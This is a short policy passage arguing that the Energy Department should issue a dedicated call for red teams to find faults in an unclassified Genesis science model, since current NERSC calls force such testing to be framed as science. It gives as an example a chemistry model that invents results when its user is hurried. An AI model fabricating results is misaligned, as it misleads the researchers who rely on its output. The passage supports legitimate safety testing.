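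A red team might get access by presenting its work as science. NERSC opened its 2026 call to newcomers but asked for "novel science outcomes" and teams with experience in using deep learning for science. A team testing whether a laboratory's chemistry model invents results when its user is in a hurry would have to present the test as chemistry research. The Energy Department could remove this difficulty by issuing one call for proposals to find faults in an unclassified Genesis model. It would also learn a good deal about how such a facility would work.
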